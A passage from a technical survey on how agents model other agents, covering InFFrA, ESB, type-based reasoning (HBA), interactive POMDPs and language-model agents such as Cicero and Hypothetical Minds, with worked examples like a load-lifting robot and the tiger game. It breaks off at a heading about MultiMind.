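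An opponent class resembles an interaction frame, and InFFrA's cycle suggests asking whether the agent checks during a game that its opponent still fits the class, or only afterwards, and what the agent does when no class fits. Rovatsos and colleagues presented identifying shortcomings in existing systems as one benefit of InFFrA, and evaluated the scheme by analysing this classifier.

In *Multiagent Learning for Open Systems*, Rovatsos, Weiß and Wolf (2003) described AdHoc, a method designed using InFFrA. They concluded from extensive experiments that it performed adequately in repeated games but had limitations that called for further improvements. In *On the Organisation of Agent Experience*, Rovatsos and Paetow later used results with AdHoc to argue for "micro-scalability", the aim of designing social reasoning to reduce the complexity an agent has to deal with.

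These results are better evidence for AdHoc than for InFFrA. If the classifier came first, InFFrA can have contributed only the changes that the analysis prompted, and its effect should be judged by comparing AdHoc before and after those changes. If InFFrA guided the design from the start, there is no earlier version to compare with. Testing InFFrA's contribution would require a second team to build or improve a classifier without it, under the same conditions. The same researchers developed both, so they knew the classifier well and might have found its weaknesses without a framework.

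### Does ESB make agents easier to design?

In 2009 Wallace and Rovatsos claimed that ESB substantially simplifies the design of agents that reason about others, but by 2015 they said only that they expected it to.

For a small set of rules, the opposite may be true. In ordinary Jason, a programmer could replace the trust mechanism's nine expectations with a number from −2 to 2, three short rules for updating it and a check that it stays in range. ESB looks better when the agent has to know whether trust can ever recover, because the Jason programmer would have to write a search through possible futures. But two of the three case studies hardly use ESB's ability to reason about the future. The norms translation has no rules about the future, and Wallace and Rovatsos concede that such rules might not seem to add much to their joint-intentions example.

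To test the claim, an experimenter could give two groups of programmers the same description of a social agent and have one group use plain Jason and the other ESB. The experimenter would time them and run the finished agents through situations the programmers hadn't seen. Each programmer would then adapt someone else's agent to a changed requirement, such as a new trust scale or a limit on how far ahead the agent may look. The second task matters more, since the main advantage claimed for a separate component is that people can reuse and change it.

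A third group should use plain Jason with a written checklist for specifying each belief's condition, test and responses. If this group did as well as the ESB group, the benefit would come from prompting designers to specify those things, which doesn't require a separate component. Wallace and Rovatsos made no such comparison. They planned to build more usable tools and try larger specifications, partly to learn more about how people engineer the social side of an agent.

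## What the planner must be told about other agents

A social component can form accurate beliefs about other agents and still pass on too little for the planner to act well. The purchasing planner received only "B will deliver", when a probability would have been enough. For other decisions, the planner also needs to know what it could find out about the other agent, or how its own actions would change that agent's behavior.

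### One load and four planners

Suppose a robot has to move a heavy load and can ask a second robot for help. Lifting together has a reward of 10 if the partner is reliable and −8 if it is unreliable and lets go halfway. Lifting alone is slow and has a reward of 3. The robot's social component estimates a 0.6 probability that the partner is reliable.

If the planner receives only the more likely label, "reliable", it lifts jointly, for an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If it receives the probability, it can compare 2.8 with the reward of 3 for lifting alone, and choose to lift alone. In this case, using the label lowers the expected reward by only 0.2.

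The robot can do much better if it can test the partner. Suppose it can ask for help with a small trial lift, which reduces its payoff by 1 and reveals whether the partner is reliable. The robot then lifts jointly with a reliable partner and alone otherwise, for an average payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 6.2. A planner that knows only that the partner has a 0.6 probability of being reliable has no reason to run the trial. It also needs to know how accurate the trial is. If the trial were right 85% of the time, the average payoff with testing would be about 4.9. If it were right less than about 63% of the time, the robot should skip the trial and lift alone.

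If the request itself makes half of the unreliable partners reliable before the trial begins, the chance of a reliable partner rises to 0.8, and the test is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 − 1 = 7.6. A planner that treats the partner as fixed still values the test at 6.2. This mistake does no harm when the deduction for testing is 1, because the planner chooses the test anyway. But it would reject the test at any deduction above 4.2, even though testing is worthwhile up to 5.6. At a deduction of 5, this planner would lift alone for 3, although testing would yield an average of 3.6.

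A planner that receives only a label for another agent cannot account for uncertainty about that agent. If it receives a probability, it can account for uncertainty, but it cannot tell what it would gain by finding out more. If it receives a fixed prediction of the other agent's behavior, it overlooks its own influence on what that agent does.

### When separation loses nothing

A summary is good enough if every belief it could stand for calls for the same action. Without a test, the robot should lift jointly when $10p - 8(1-p) > 3$, where $p$ is the probability that the partner is reliable, so $p$ must exceed about 0.61. If the social component used the label "reliable" only above that threshold, the planner would do as well with the label as with the exact probability. With a cut-off of 0.5, the planner would wrongly choose to lift jointly whenever $p$ was between 0.5 and 0.61.

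The right cut-off depends on the payoffs. If lifting alone had a payoff of 6, the cut-off would be about 0.78. To set it, the social component would therefore need information about the planner's options and would have to change whenever those options did, which defeats much of the purpose of separating the two. If the social component passes on a probability instead, the planner can apply its own payoffs.

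A probability is enough for a single decision if the agent can't learn anything useful first and the other agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what the agent does. If the behaviour does depend on the agent's next action, the social component can supply one prediction for each possible action. In a longer interaction, the planner needs predictions of how the social component's beliefs would change after each possible exchange, such as the robot asking for a trial and the partner refusing, and of what the partner would do next. A planner that can get all such predictions accurately loses nothing through separation. The losses in the load example occur because the interface passes too little information, and a designer can fix that without merging the components.

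Many methods for modelling other agents give the planner limited information. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) contrasts models that predict actions with models that assign a class, such as "aggressive" or "very trustworthy". A planner can include predicted actions in its calculations, whereas a class is usually used to select an if-then rule or a strategy prepared in advance. Other methods infer an agent's goal and plan but often don't predict its next action. A robot that knows its partner means to load a truck may still not know which aisle the partner will enter first.

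ESB's beliefs mostly work like class labels. Its rules about future beliefs let an agent work out whether a belief could ever change, but not how likely the change is or what the agent would gain by causing it.

### Type-based reasoning

Type-based reasoning gives the planner much more. A type is a complete description of how another agent might behave. In practice, it is a program that takes the interaction history and returns a probability for each action the other agent could take next. The agent starts with a set of candidate types, which may come from an expert, recorded data or earlier partners. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) traces the idea to John Harsanyi's work on games in which players lack information about one another.

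The agent gives each type a starting probability $P(\theta)$ and revises it by Bayes' rule as it observes the other agent's actions:

$$P(\theta \mid H) = \frac{L(H \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} L(H \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}, \qquad L(H \mid \theta) = \prod_{\tau} \pi(a_j^{\tau} \mid H^{\tau}, \theta).$$

Here $H$ is the history so far, and $\pi(a_j^{\tau} \mid H^{\tau}, \theta)$ is the probability that an agent of type $\theta$ would take the action that the other agent, $j$, took at step $\tau$. The more probable the observed actions are under a type, the more that type's probability rises.

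Suppose reliable partners arrive on time 90% of the time and unreliable ones 30% of the time. If the partner arrives on time once, the robot's probability that it is reliable rises from 0.6 to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 0.82. That is above the cut-off of 0.61, so the robot should now lift jointly. If the partner is late, the probability falls to about 0.18.

The planner then looks for the best response to this mixture of types. One version, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), combines Harsanyi's formula for responding to uncertain types with Richard Bellman's equation for planning over several steps. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) presents it as a rule for an agent that has to work with strangers, using types that its designer supplies. With one other agent, the value of an action $a_i$ is

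$$E(a_i \mid \hat H) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid \hat H) \sum_{a_j} \pi(a_j \mid \hat H, \theta)\; Q(a_i, a_j \mid \hat H),$$

$$Q(a \mid \hat H) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \Big[ u(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a_i'} E(a_i' \mid \hat H, a, s') \Big].$$

The first line averages over the types and over what each type would do. In the second, $a$ is both agents' actions together, $T$ is the probability that these actions change the situation from $s$ to $s'$, $u$ is the immediate payoff, and $\gamma$ discounts later payoffs. Each line uses the result of the other, so the agent works through a tree of possible futures.

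The hat on $\hat H$ marks a history that may include imagined events. When the load-lifting robot considers a trial, it works out what it would believe after a success and after a failure, and what it would do in each case. The value of an action therefore includes the value of what the agent would learn from it, so the designer doesn't need a separate rule to make the agent explore. The calculation also accounts for the agent's influence on others, because each type's predicted actions depend on what the agent has done in the imagined history.

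A small change to the formula removes the first benefit. *E-HBA* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019) gives a version for repeated games that holds the type probabilities at their present values throughout the imagined future. If the load-lifting robot planned this way with a fixed partner, it would expect its belief to stay at 0.6 whatever the trial showed, and would therefore expect to lift alone afterwards. It would value the trial at 3 − 1 = 2 and never test anyone. Albrecht and Stone describe a compromise by Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, in which the planner allows for one change of belief and then holds the belief constant. That would be enough for the load example, where one trial removes the uncertainty.

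Full lookahead takes a lot of computation, as it did with the expectation graph. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge that HBA's running time grows exponentially with the number of agents and with how far it looks ahead.

### Early influence in repeated games

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* provides some evidence that influence matters, from an experiment on starting probabilities. Albrecht and colleagues used 78 different games in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions. HBA received ten candidate types, always including the true one. The opponent either followed a randomly generated type for 100 rounds or learned from HBA's behaviour for 10,000 rounds.

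HBA usually identified the opponent's true type within 20 rounds, and often within three to five, but its starting probabilities still often had a significant effect on its long-term payoffs. According to Albrecht and colleagues, different starting probabilities led HBA to make different opening moves, and the opponent adapted to those moves, which changed the course of the game.

Looking further ahead sometimes reduced the effect, because HBA could detect a poor opening and recover from it. But looking only somewhat further ahead could increase the effect. A planner that looks only a few moves ahead may open the same way whatever its starting probabilities, because the types differ only later in the game. A planner that looks far enough ahead to include those differences chooses its opening based on the type it rates most likely.

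A separate social component tuned only for accurate predictions would miss the effect of starting probabilities on payoffs. Two sets of starting probabilities could lead to equally accurate predictions after 20 rounds and still produce different payoffs.

### Interactive POMDPs

HBA assumes that an agent can see the situation and everyone's past actions. When it can't, as is often the case, the standard planning model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and uses them to choose actions. However, an ordinary POMDP does not represent beliefs about another agent. It treats that agent's actions as random noise with a fixed distribution.

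Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended the model to interactive POMDPs. In place of the physical states $S$, agent $i$ considers pairs of a physical state and a model of the other agent $j$:

$$IS_i = S \times M_j.$$

Some of the models in $M_j$ are simple, for example that $j$ chooses each action with a fixed probability. Others treat $j$ as a rational planner with its own beliefs, abilities and preferences. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call this second kind of model a type, $\theta_j$. It consists of $j$'s current belief $b_j$ and a "frame", which holds everything else about $j$, such as its preferences and how well it can observe. (These frames have nothing to do with the interaction frames of InFFrA.)

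After acting and making an observation $o_i$, agent $i$ updates its belief like this:

$$b_i^t(s^t,\theta_j^t) = \beta \sum_{s^{t-1},\,\theta_j^{t-1}} b_i^{t-1}(s^{t-1},\theta_j^{t-1}) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid \theta_j^{t-1})\; T_i(s^{t-1},a,s^t)\; O_i(s^t,a,o_i) \sum_{o_j} O_j(s^t,a,o_j)\; \tau(b_j^{t-1},a_j,o_j,b_j^t).$$

The first sum covers only earlier types with the same frame as $\theta_j^t$, and $\beta$ scales the results so that they add up to 1. The rest combines four considerations:

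1. **What $j$ did.** $P(a_j \mid \theta_j^{t-1})$ is the probability that $j$ would take action $a_j$ given its earlier beliefs. To find it, $i$ has to solve $j$'s planning problem.
2. **What happened to the world.** $T_i$ is the probability that the two actions together, $a$, led from the old physical state to the new one.
3. **What $i$ observed.** $O_i$ is the probability of $i$'s observation in the new state.
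4. **What $j$ observed and concluded.** $O_j$ is the probability of each observation that $j$ might have made. $\tau$ is 1 if that observation would have changed $j$'s old belief into the new one, and 0 otherwise.

### The tiger game

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a game in which two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. Agent $i$ can't see what $j$ does, but doors creak, and from what it hears $i$ can tell with 90% accuracy whether $j$ opened a door and which one.

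Suppose $i$ has no idea where the tiger is and knows that $j$ has no idea either. An uninformed agent should listen, so $i$ predicts that $j$ will listen. After one growl, $j$ will give a probability of 0.85 or 0.15 to the tiger being on the left. Agent $i$ also listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. Its belief changes as follows:

| Where the tiger is | $j$'s probability for "left" | $i$'s prediction | $i$'s belief after the growl |
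|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

So agent $i$ learns about both the tiger and $j$ from one growl. It now gives a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left and 0.745 to $j$ thinking so too. The second probability helps $i$ predict whether $j$ is about to open a door, which would make the growls useless.

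The planner uses the updated belief to find the best action:

$$U(\theta_i) = \max_{a_i} \Big\{ \sum_{is} ER_i(is,a_i)\, b_i(is) + \gamma \sum_{o_i} P(o_i \mid a_i, b_i)\; U\big(\langle SE(b_i,a_i,o_i),\, \hat\theta_i \rangle\big) \Big\}.$$

$ER_i$ is the immediate reward, averaged over $j$'s possible actions. $SE$ is the belief update above, and $\hat\theta_i$ is $i$'s own frame. The planner runs the update for every observation it might make to compute the value of listening once more before opening a door.

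Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this agent with one that treats $j$ as noise, always giving it a 10% chance of opening each door. In a three-step game where $i$ started out knowing nothing about $j$'s beliefs, the interactive model could predict after one round that $j$ would listen with a probability of about 97%. The two models did equally well in a one-step game. The interactive model did better over two steps because it allowed for $j$ behaving differently as the end approached. Its advantage grew over three steps, when $j$'s changing beliefs also began to matter. This shows that a better model of others can help even if their actions don't affect the agent's payoff directly. But the comparison favoured the interactive model, because $i$ knew everything about $j$ except its beliefs.

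### Where does modelling end and planning begin?

Both approaches specify modelling and planning separately. In type-based reasoning, a designer can add or replace types without changing the planner. In an interactive POMDP, the belief update and the planning step have separate equations. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe their approach as predicting what the others will do, then choosing the agent's own action. A designer can check the belief update separately by running it on recorded interactions and comparing its predictions with what the other agents did.

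The computation is much less separate. HBA's planner calls the types and the belief update at every point in its tree of possible futures, so giving it a single belief at the start is not enough. In an interactive POMDP, the planner calls the belief update to compute how beliefs might change, and the belief update in turn has to solve $j$'s planning problem to predict $j$'s actions. If $j$ is also modelling $i$, that problem contains another belief update.

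This makes it harder to give social reasoning its own budget. Limiting how carefully $i$ solves $j$'s planning problem makes $i$'s beliefs less accurate, and limiting how often the planner may call the belief update makes tests look less valuable. ESB avoids the problem by running its social reasoning once per cycle and passing the results to the planner, but the planner then can't query the beliefs that would result from a test.

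Interactive POMDPs also restrict how one agent can influence another. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that an agent's actions never change another agent's model directly. Agent $i$ can change $j$'s beliefs only by doing something that $j$ observes, and it can't change $j$'s frame, which includes $j$'s preferences. If the request in the load example works because the partner infers that the robot will return the favour, an interactive POMDP can represent it. If the request makes the partner care more about helping, it changes the partner's preferences, and the designer would have to represent the change another way, for example by making "the partner has agreed to help" part of the physical state.

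### Finite nesting and its cost

If $i$'s model of $j$ contains $j$'s model of $i$, and so on without end, no program can compute the exact belief. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build the models up from level 0, where an agent treats others as noise and solves an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 agent can also consider level-1 models. The hierarchy is much like the one in level-k models.

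If the agent considers at most $M$ models at each level, solving an interactive POMDP of level $l$ requires solving on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs, each already hard to solve. Even with a fixed number of steps, exact solutions quickly become impractical as the problem grows, and when the number of steps is unlimited, no program can solve every case.

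The limit on nesting also means that an agent at level 2 has no model of an opponent at level 2 or above, so it may fail to predict what a more sophisticated opponent will do. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that some such limit is unavoidable, because an agent that modelled everyone perfectly would have to model others modelling it.

### When no candidate is right

Everything so far assumes that the true behaviour, or something close to it, is among the candidates. Bayes' rule does not reveal when this assumption is false, because it only compares the candidates with one another. Suppose the robot's partner can hold light loads but not heavy ones, and the robot considers only "reliable" and "unreliable". The partner passes the trial with a light load, so the robot raises the probability of "reliable" and trusts the partner with a heavy load, which the partner drops. More trials with light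 loads beforehand would only have made the robot more confident that the partner was reliable.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that HBA's predictions eventually become correct if the candidates include the other agent's true type, that type never changes, and every candidate starts with a probability above zero. The agent may still not identify the type, because two types may behave the same way in every situation that occurs. If the partner changes type, the updating can fail completely. For example, if the only candidates are "always choose A" and "always choose B", a partner that switches between them will eventually have chosen both actions. Under each candidate, one of those actions was impossible, so both probabilities are zero and Bayes' rule has no answer.

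Albrecht and colleagues also consider adding a type's probabilities for the observed actions instead of multiplying them. This works for the switching partner but can give the wrong result for a constant one. If the partner always chooses A, and the other candidate type chooses A and B equally often, the sum rule's probability for the true type settles at 2/3 when it should reach 1.

Wrong candidates don't always cause harm. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, the partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent completes its task as soon as it makes the same choice as the partner. One candidate always goes right, and the other repeats the sequence left, right, right. Each is correct only about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" for the second move, so the agent succeeds by the second move at the latest.

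If the only candidate instead alternates in the opposite order, right then left, the agent follows its prediction and makes the wrong choice every time, always expecting the next attempt to succeed. This assumes the candidate allows for a small chance of a slip, say 1%, because otherwise Bayes' rule would be undefined after the first wrong prediction. As the sole candidate, it keeps a probability of 100% however often it is wrong. Albrecht and colleagues call a set of candidates "critical" if it can keep an agent failing in this way. They suggest including a candidate that learns from the partner's behaviour, since it would eventually predict the alternation correctly and become the most probable.

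A planner can also do well with candidate types that are only approximately correct. Albrecht and Stone report that Barrett and colleagues' agents performed well in a pursuit game when the candidate set lacked their teammates' true types, as long as it contained sufficiently similar ones.

### Detecting a wrong model

An agent can also check whether its best candidate fits the other agent's behavior. The test by Albrecht and colleagues uses the candidate to generate artificial action sequences, then compares how well the real and artificial actions fit the candidate's predictions. If the real actions would be very unusual for that candidate, the agent rejects it and can fall back on a cautious plan.

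The test was often close to 100% accurate with suitable scoring rules against opponents that chose actions at random according to preset probabilities, even when there were 20 possible actions. One round of testing took less than 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor of the time, so computing time is not the obstacle.

The test was less successful with opponents that adapted to the agent. It usually accepted correct candidates but rejected wrong ones inconsistently. A wrong candidate can pass if the agent does nothing to expose it, as with the copier and the unconditional cooperator that AdHoc had to tell apart. When the agent acted at random, it saw more of the opponent's behaviour and rejected wrong candidates more often. But Albrecht and Stone warn that exploratory actions may influence the other agent in unintended ways. The planner may therefore need to act in order to check a model,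 and it has to weigh the possible drawbacks of doing so.

Albrecht and colleagues take a different approach in *E-HBA*. Their agent chooses among a set of ready-made strategies by mixing the average payoff each one has earned, $\bar U$, with the payoff that the type-based model predicts for it, $U^*$:

$$(1 - C)\,\bar U + C\,U^*.$$

$C$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises when the other agent takes the actions that the types predicted as most likely. A planner needs $C$ as well as the type probabilities, because a probability of 0.9 for one type means little if all the types predict badly. In the same set of 78 games, the mixture could do significantly better than past payoffs alone when the true type or a similar one was among the candidates, and otherwise did about as well.

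Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the measure, which is that a type that assigns all actions equal probability gets the maximum confidence of 1, since any action the agent takes was as likely as the others. A designer would have to keep such uninformative types out of the set or choose a different measure.

### What approximate planners give up

Exact planning takes so much computation that practical systems use approximations, which can bring back the losses in the load example. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) replace the full belief with a random sample of possible states and models, and do the same at each level of nesting. Beliefs then take less memory to store and less computation to update, but the agent still has to compare the same number of plans. Another method, interactive point-based value iteration,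 reduces the computation needed for planning, but according to *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), the size of its beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps the other agent plans ahead.

*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) compares several planners that reason about the types of other agents. In one case, an agent had to get past another that was following a shortest path on a three-by-three grid. A planner that took full account of its uncertainty needed 5 steps, and one using a common shortcut called QMDP needed 6. Two planners that ignored uncertainty when planning both needed 7, even though one of them updated its beliefs about the other agent. This is only one small case, but like the load example, it suggests that better beliefs don't help a planner that can't use them.

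QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, whatever that action is. In the load example, it would value the trial at 6.2, which is correct. But if the robot could also wait without penalty, QMDP would value waiting at 7.2, because it assumes the robot will know the partner's type afterwards. The robot would wait, learn nothing, and make the same calculation again.

Other planners account for uncertainty but examine only some of the possible futures. In another case from the 2025 comparison, a planner that searched every option had time to look only one step ahead and turned late to avoid the other agents. A planner that used Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the most promising options, looked further ahead in the time it had and went around them much earlier.

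*Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026) uses a similar search for a robot that has to intercept a moving target in a crowd. The planner samples possible movements of the people around it and builds a tree of its own actions until its computing budget runs out. It then carries out whichever first action has the highest estimated value. The limited budget keeps the tree shallow, so the planner uses quick simulations to estimate what happens beyond it.

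A fixed computing budget lets the designer know in advance how much computation the planner will use, but harder problems then get a shallower search. This is a particular problem for testing and influencing other agents, because both sacrifice some reward now for a later gain. A load-lifting robot that looked only one step ahead would count the trial as a loss of 1 and lift alone. Quick simulations beyond the search tree can correct this, but only if the simulated robot uses what it learned from the trial to decide whether to lift jointly.

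## Separate modules for modelling others in language-model agents

A developer can also use one language-model call to describe what another agent is doing and a second to decide how to respond. The first call acts as a theory-of-mind module, and its output may be a sentence such as "my opponent always plays scissors". The developer doesn't have to list candidate types in advance and can read the agent's view of others in plain English. But the second call may misread or ignore the description.

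### Cicero

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, used language models to interpret and write messages but left the planning to a separate algorithm. Its developers, the Meta Fundamental AI Research Diplomacy Team, described it in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning*. In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time, and nothing obliges them to keep a promise. Cicero handled a turn roughly like this:

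1. A model trained on human games predicted each player's orders from the board and the conversations so far.
2. The planner adjusted these predictions, on the assumption that players favour orders that benefit them but still play much as humans do.
3. The planner chose Cicero's own orders in the light of the adjusted predictions. These orders, along with orders for the other player that would suit both sides, became the "intents" for the next message.
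4. A dialogue model wrote a message to fit the intents, and filters discarded messages that were nonsensical or strategically poor.
5. When a reply arrived, Cicero went back to the first step.

In the second step, the probability that player $i$ gives orders $a$ is

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, \exp\!\big(Q_i(a)/\lambda\big),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the prediction learned from human games, $Q_i$ is how much the orders are worth to player $i$, and $\lambda$ controls how closely the planner sticks to the learned prediction. Suppose the learned prediction is an 80% chance that Germany holds its position and a 20% chance that it attacks, and that holding is worth 0.3 to Germany and attacking 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the chance of an attack rises to about 65%. With $\lambda = 1$, it rises only to 23%.

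Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The league games did not include a version of Cicero without the predictions, so they don't show how much the separate model of other players contributed.

### How Hypothetical Minds tests its guesses

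*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang et al., 2024) used GPT-4 both to model other agents and to plan actions. Its main test was Running With Scissors, a game from the Melting Pot benchmark. Two players walk around a grid collecting items that stand for rock, paper or scissors. When one fires a beam at the other, they duel, and the payoff depends on what each has collected. The agent sees only nearby squares and never sees its opponent's collection. Some opponents always play the same thing, while others respond to what the agent played last.

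After each duel, the theory-of-mind module goes through five steps:

1. **Infer the opponent's move.** GPT-4 estimates what the opponent played from the agent's own collection and the payoff.
2. **Score earlier hypotheses.** Each hypothesis gains value if it predicted that move correctly and loses value otherwise.
3. **Propose a hypothesis.** GPT-4 reads the history and the best earlier hypotheses, then writes a new or improved one.
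4. **Predict the next move.** GPT-4 makes a separate prediction from the new hypothesis and from each of the five best earlier ones.
5. **Choose a counter.** In the same call as the prediction, GPT-4 decides what the agent should collect.

Another call turns this target into a few movement commands, and an ordinary path-finding program carries them out.

The score $V$ of a hypothesis starts at 0 and changes after each prediction:

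$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V),$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Once $V$ reaches 0.7, the agent treats the hypothesis as validated, relies on it and stops generating new ones. Four correct predictions in a row raise the score to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so a new hypothesis needs at least four duels. A single wrong prediction then lowers 0.76 to 0.23. Even a perfect score of 1 would fall to 0.4, so one surprise always ends validation.

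By default, the agent then relies on its newest hypothesis rather than the one with the highest score. This makes sense if the opponent has changed strategy, but not if the opponent has kept the same strategy and made a single mistake. The prompt includes an instruction for GPT-4 to repeat a hypothesis that already explains the history well, which reduces the problem. Developers can also set the code to use the highest-scoring hypothesis instead.

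The theory-of-mind module makes eight calls after each duel until it has validated a hypothesis about the opponent, and two after each duel from then on. A reasoning strategy in ESB is also meant to limit social reasoning, but here the limit depends on how accurate the module's predictions are.

In the two-player game, the planner receives only one hypothesis, so it loses the information that any point prediction leaves out. In an eight-player version, it also receives each hypothesis's score and is prompted to seek out opponents it understands well. ToM-agent, a conversational agent described in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), likewise keeps its confidence in a belief separate from the belief and can revise either.

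### What the module adds

Cross and colleagues compared Hypothetical Minds with three other GPT-4 agents. ReAct reasons and chooses its next movements in one step, without a theory-of-mind module. PlanReAct first writes a high-level plan in a separate call. Reflexion adds calls that evaluate the last plan and draw lessons from it. The table shows the published rewards, averaged over all scenarios in each environment.

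| Agent | Scissors, two players | Scissors, eight players | Cooking together | Prisoner's dilemma | Dollars and minutes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 8.2 | −1.9 | 288 | 39.2 | 6 and 14 |
| PlanReAct | 12.8 | −2.2 | 384 | 37.8 | 4 and 21 |
| Reflexion | 16.7 | 2.7 | 365 | 37.7 | 8 and 42 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 44.9 | 14.3 | 518 | 40.8 | 10 and 45 |

The last column is for 1,000 steps of the two-player game, at the prices of the time.

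The theory-of-mind module in Hypothetical Minds predicts the opponent and also chooses what to collect, so removing it removes part of the planner too. PlanReAct is the best comparison because it has a high-level planning step but no theory-of-mind module. In the two-player game, PlanReAct scores about 5 points higher than ReAct, and Hypothetical Minds scores about 32 points higher than PlanReAct. The module also more than doubles the price of an episode.

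The cooking results suggest that the module helps most when the partner's behaviour is worth modelling. Hypothetical Minds also used Reflexion's evaluation step in this game, so Reflexion is the closer comparison. Hypothetical Minds earned 628 to Reflexion's 293 with a skilled partner, and 427 to 398 with a partner that never moved.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the module made little difference. Cross and colleagues suggest that the language-model agents all settled on the same simple rules, such as defecting against a fixed opponent and copying an adaptive one. OPRE, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, averaged about 49 and beat Hypothetical Minds in eight of the ten scenarios. But it earned almost nothing in the two-player scissors game.

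### Splitting the calls or testing the guesses?

A theory-of-mind module like this one divides one large question into several smaller ones and tests its answers against what the other agent does next. Cross and colleagues ran five versions of the module in the two-player game to separate the effects of these two changes.

| Version | Separate calls | Tests hypotheses | Asks about the opponent's strategy | Result |
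|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined call | No | No | Yes | Worse than separate calls in most scenarios |
| Separate calls | Yes | No | Yes | Better than one call in most scenarios |
| Separate calls with testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least 10 in every scenario |
| Full module, with testing and refinement | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least 10 in every scenario, and good against the opponent that counters the agent's last move |
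| Testing and refinement without theory-of-mind prompts | Yes | By reward | No | Good against adaptive opponents, poor against fixed ones |

Cross and colleagues published most of these results as bar charts and gave exact averages only for the full module, ranging from 12.9 to 63.8, so the order of the versions is clearer than the size of each gain. Splitting the calls helped in most scenarios, and testing hypotheses made the agent reliable across all of them. Without testing, GPT-4 could often but not consistently find the right hypothesis, and an agent that starts afresh after every duel may lose a good guess.

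The last version is harder to interpret. It prompts GPT-4 for a good strategy without prompting it to work out what the opponent is doing. Against an opponent that always played rock, GPT-4 produced a long list of general advice, including adding some randomness after a win, when it only needed to play paper. Cross and colleagues conclude that without an explicit model of the opponent, GPT-4 plans as if the opponent were as adaptive as it is.

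But the standard prompts also include a hint that the opponent may play the same thing every time and isn't necessarily a smart agent. If this version lost that hint along with the questions about the opponent, the missing hint may account for some of the difference. The version also scored its strategies by reward instead of by predictions. For strategies it hadn't used, it prompted GPT-4 to imagine the result and counted a good one as 3. Validation also required a score of 3, which repeated imagined successes could approach but never reach. So the comparison doesn't isolate the value of thinking about the opponent.

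*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) later tested Hypothetical Minds, running on GPT-4o, in 300 rounds of ordinary rock, paper, scissors, without the grid. Seven opponents each followed a pattern 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat their own last move. The full agent won 74–77% of rounds against three of the four opponents with simple patterns, where chance is 33%. A ReAct agent without the module won 14–50% against the simple opponents. When GPT-4o was asked for a move without any reasoning, it performed at or below chance against six of the seven opponents.

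To see how much testing mattered, Cross and colleagues varied how many earlier hypotheses the module kept and scored. Performance improved greatly when the module kept one instead of none, but hardly changed as the number rose from one to nine. Testing in this game therefore helped mainly by letting the module remember a good guess, and comparing many guesses added little. Keeping only one earlier hypothesis would also reduce the original design's calls per duel before validation from eight to four.

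Dividing a problem into separate calls can also help when there are no other agents to model. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) divided planning among six GPT-4 modules, which set subgoals, propose actions, reject illegal ones, predict the next state, judge how promising it is and decide when the agent has reached its goal. On the three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, this agent solved almost seven times as many problems as GPT-4 asked directly, and it proposed no illegal moves. It also did better than a group of GPT-4 instances that all had the same job and debated the answer, so extra calls alone don't explain the improvement.

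Mondal and colleagues point to earlier findings that may explain why specialised calls help. A language model planning a route may propose walking between two unconnected rooms, even though it identifies the move as impossible when asked about it separately. Similarly, GPT-4 might work out an opponent's pattern when asked but fail to do so while also deciding where to walk. So some of the gain from a theory-of-mind module probably comes from asking one question at a time, and would appear whatever the question was about. The gain from testing guesses depends more on the subject being another agent, because that agent's next move provides a regular check on each guess.

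### MultiMind's cheap predictor

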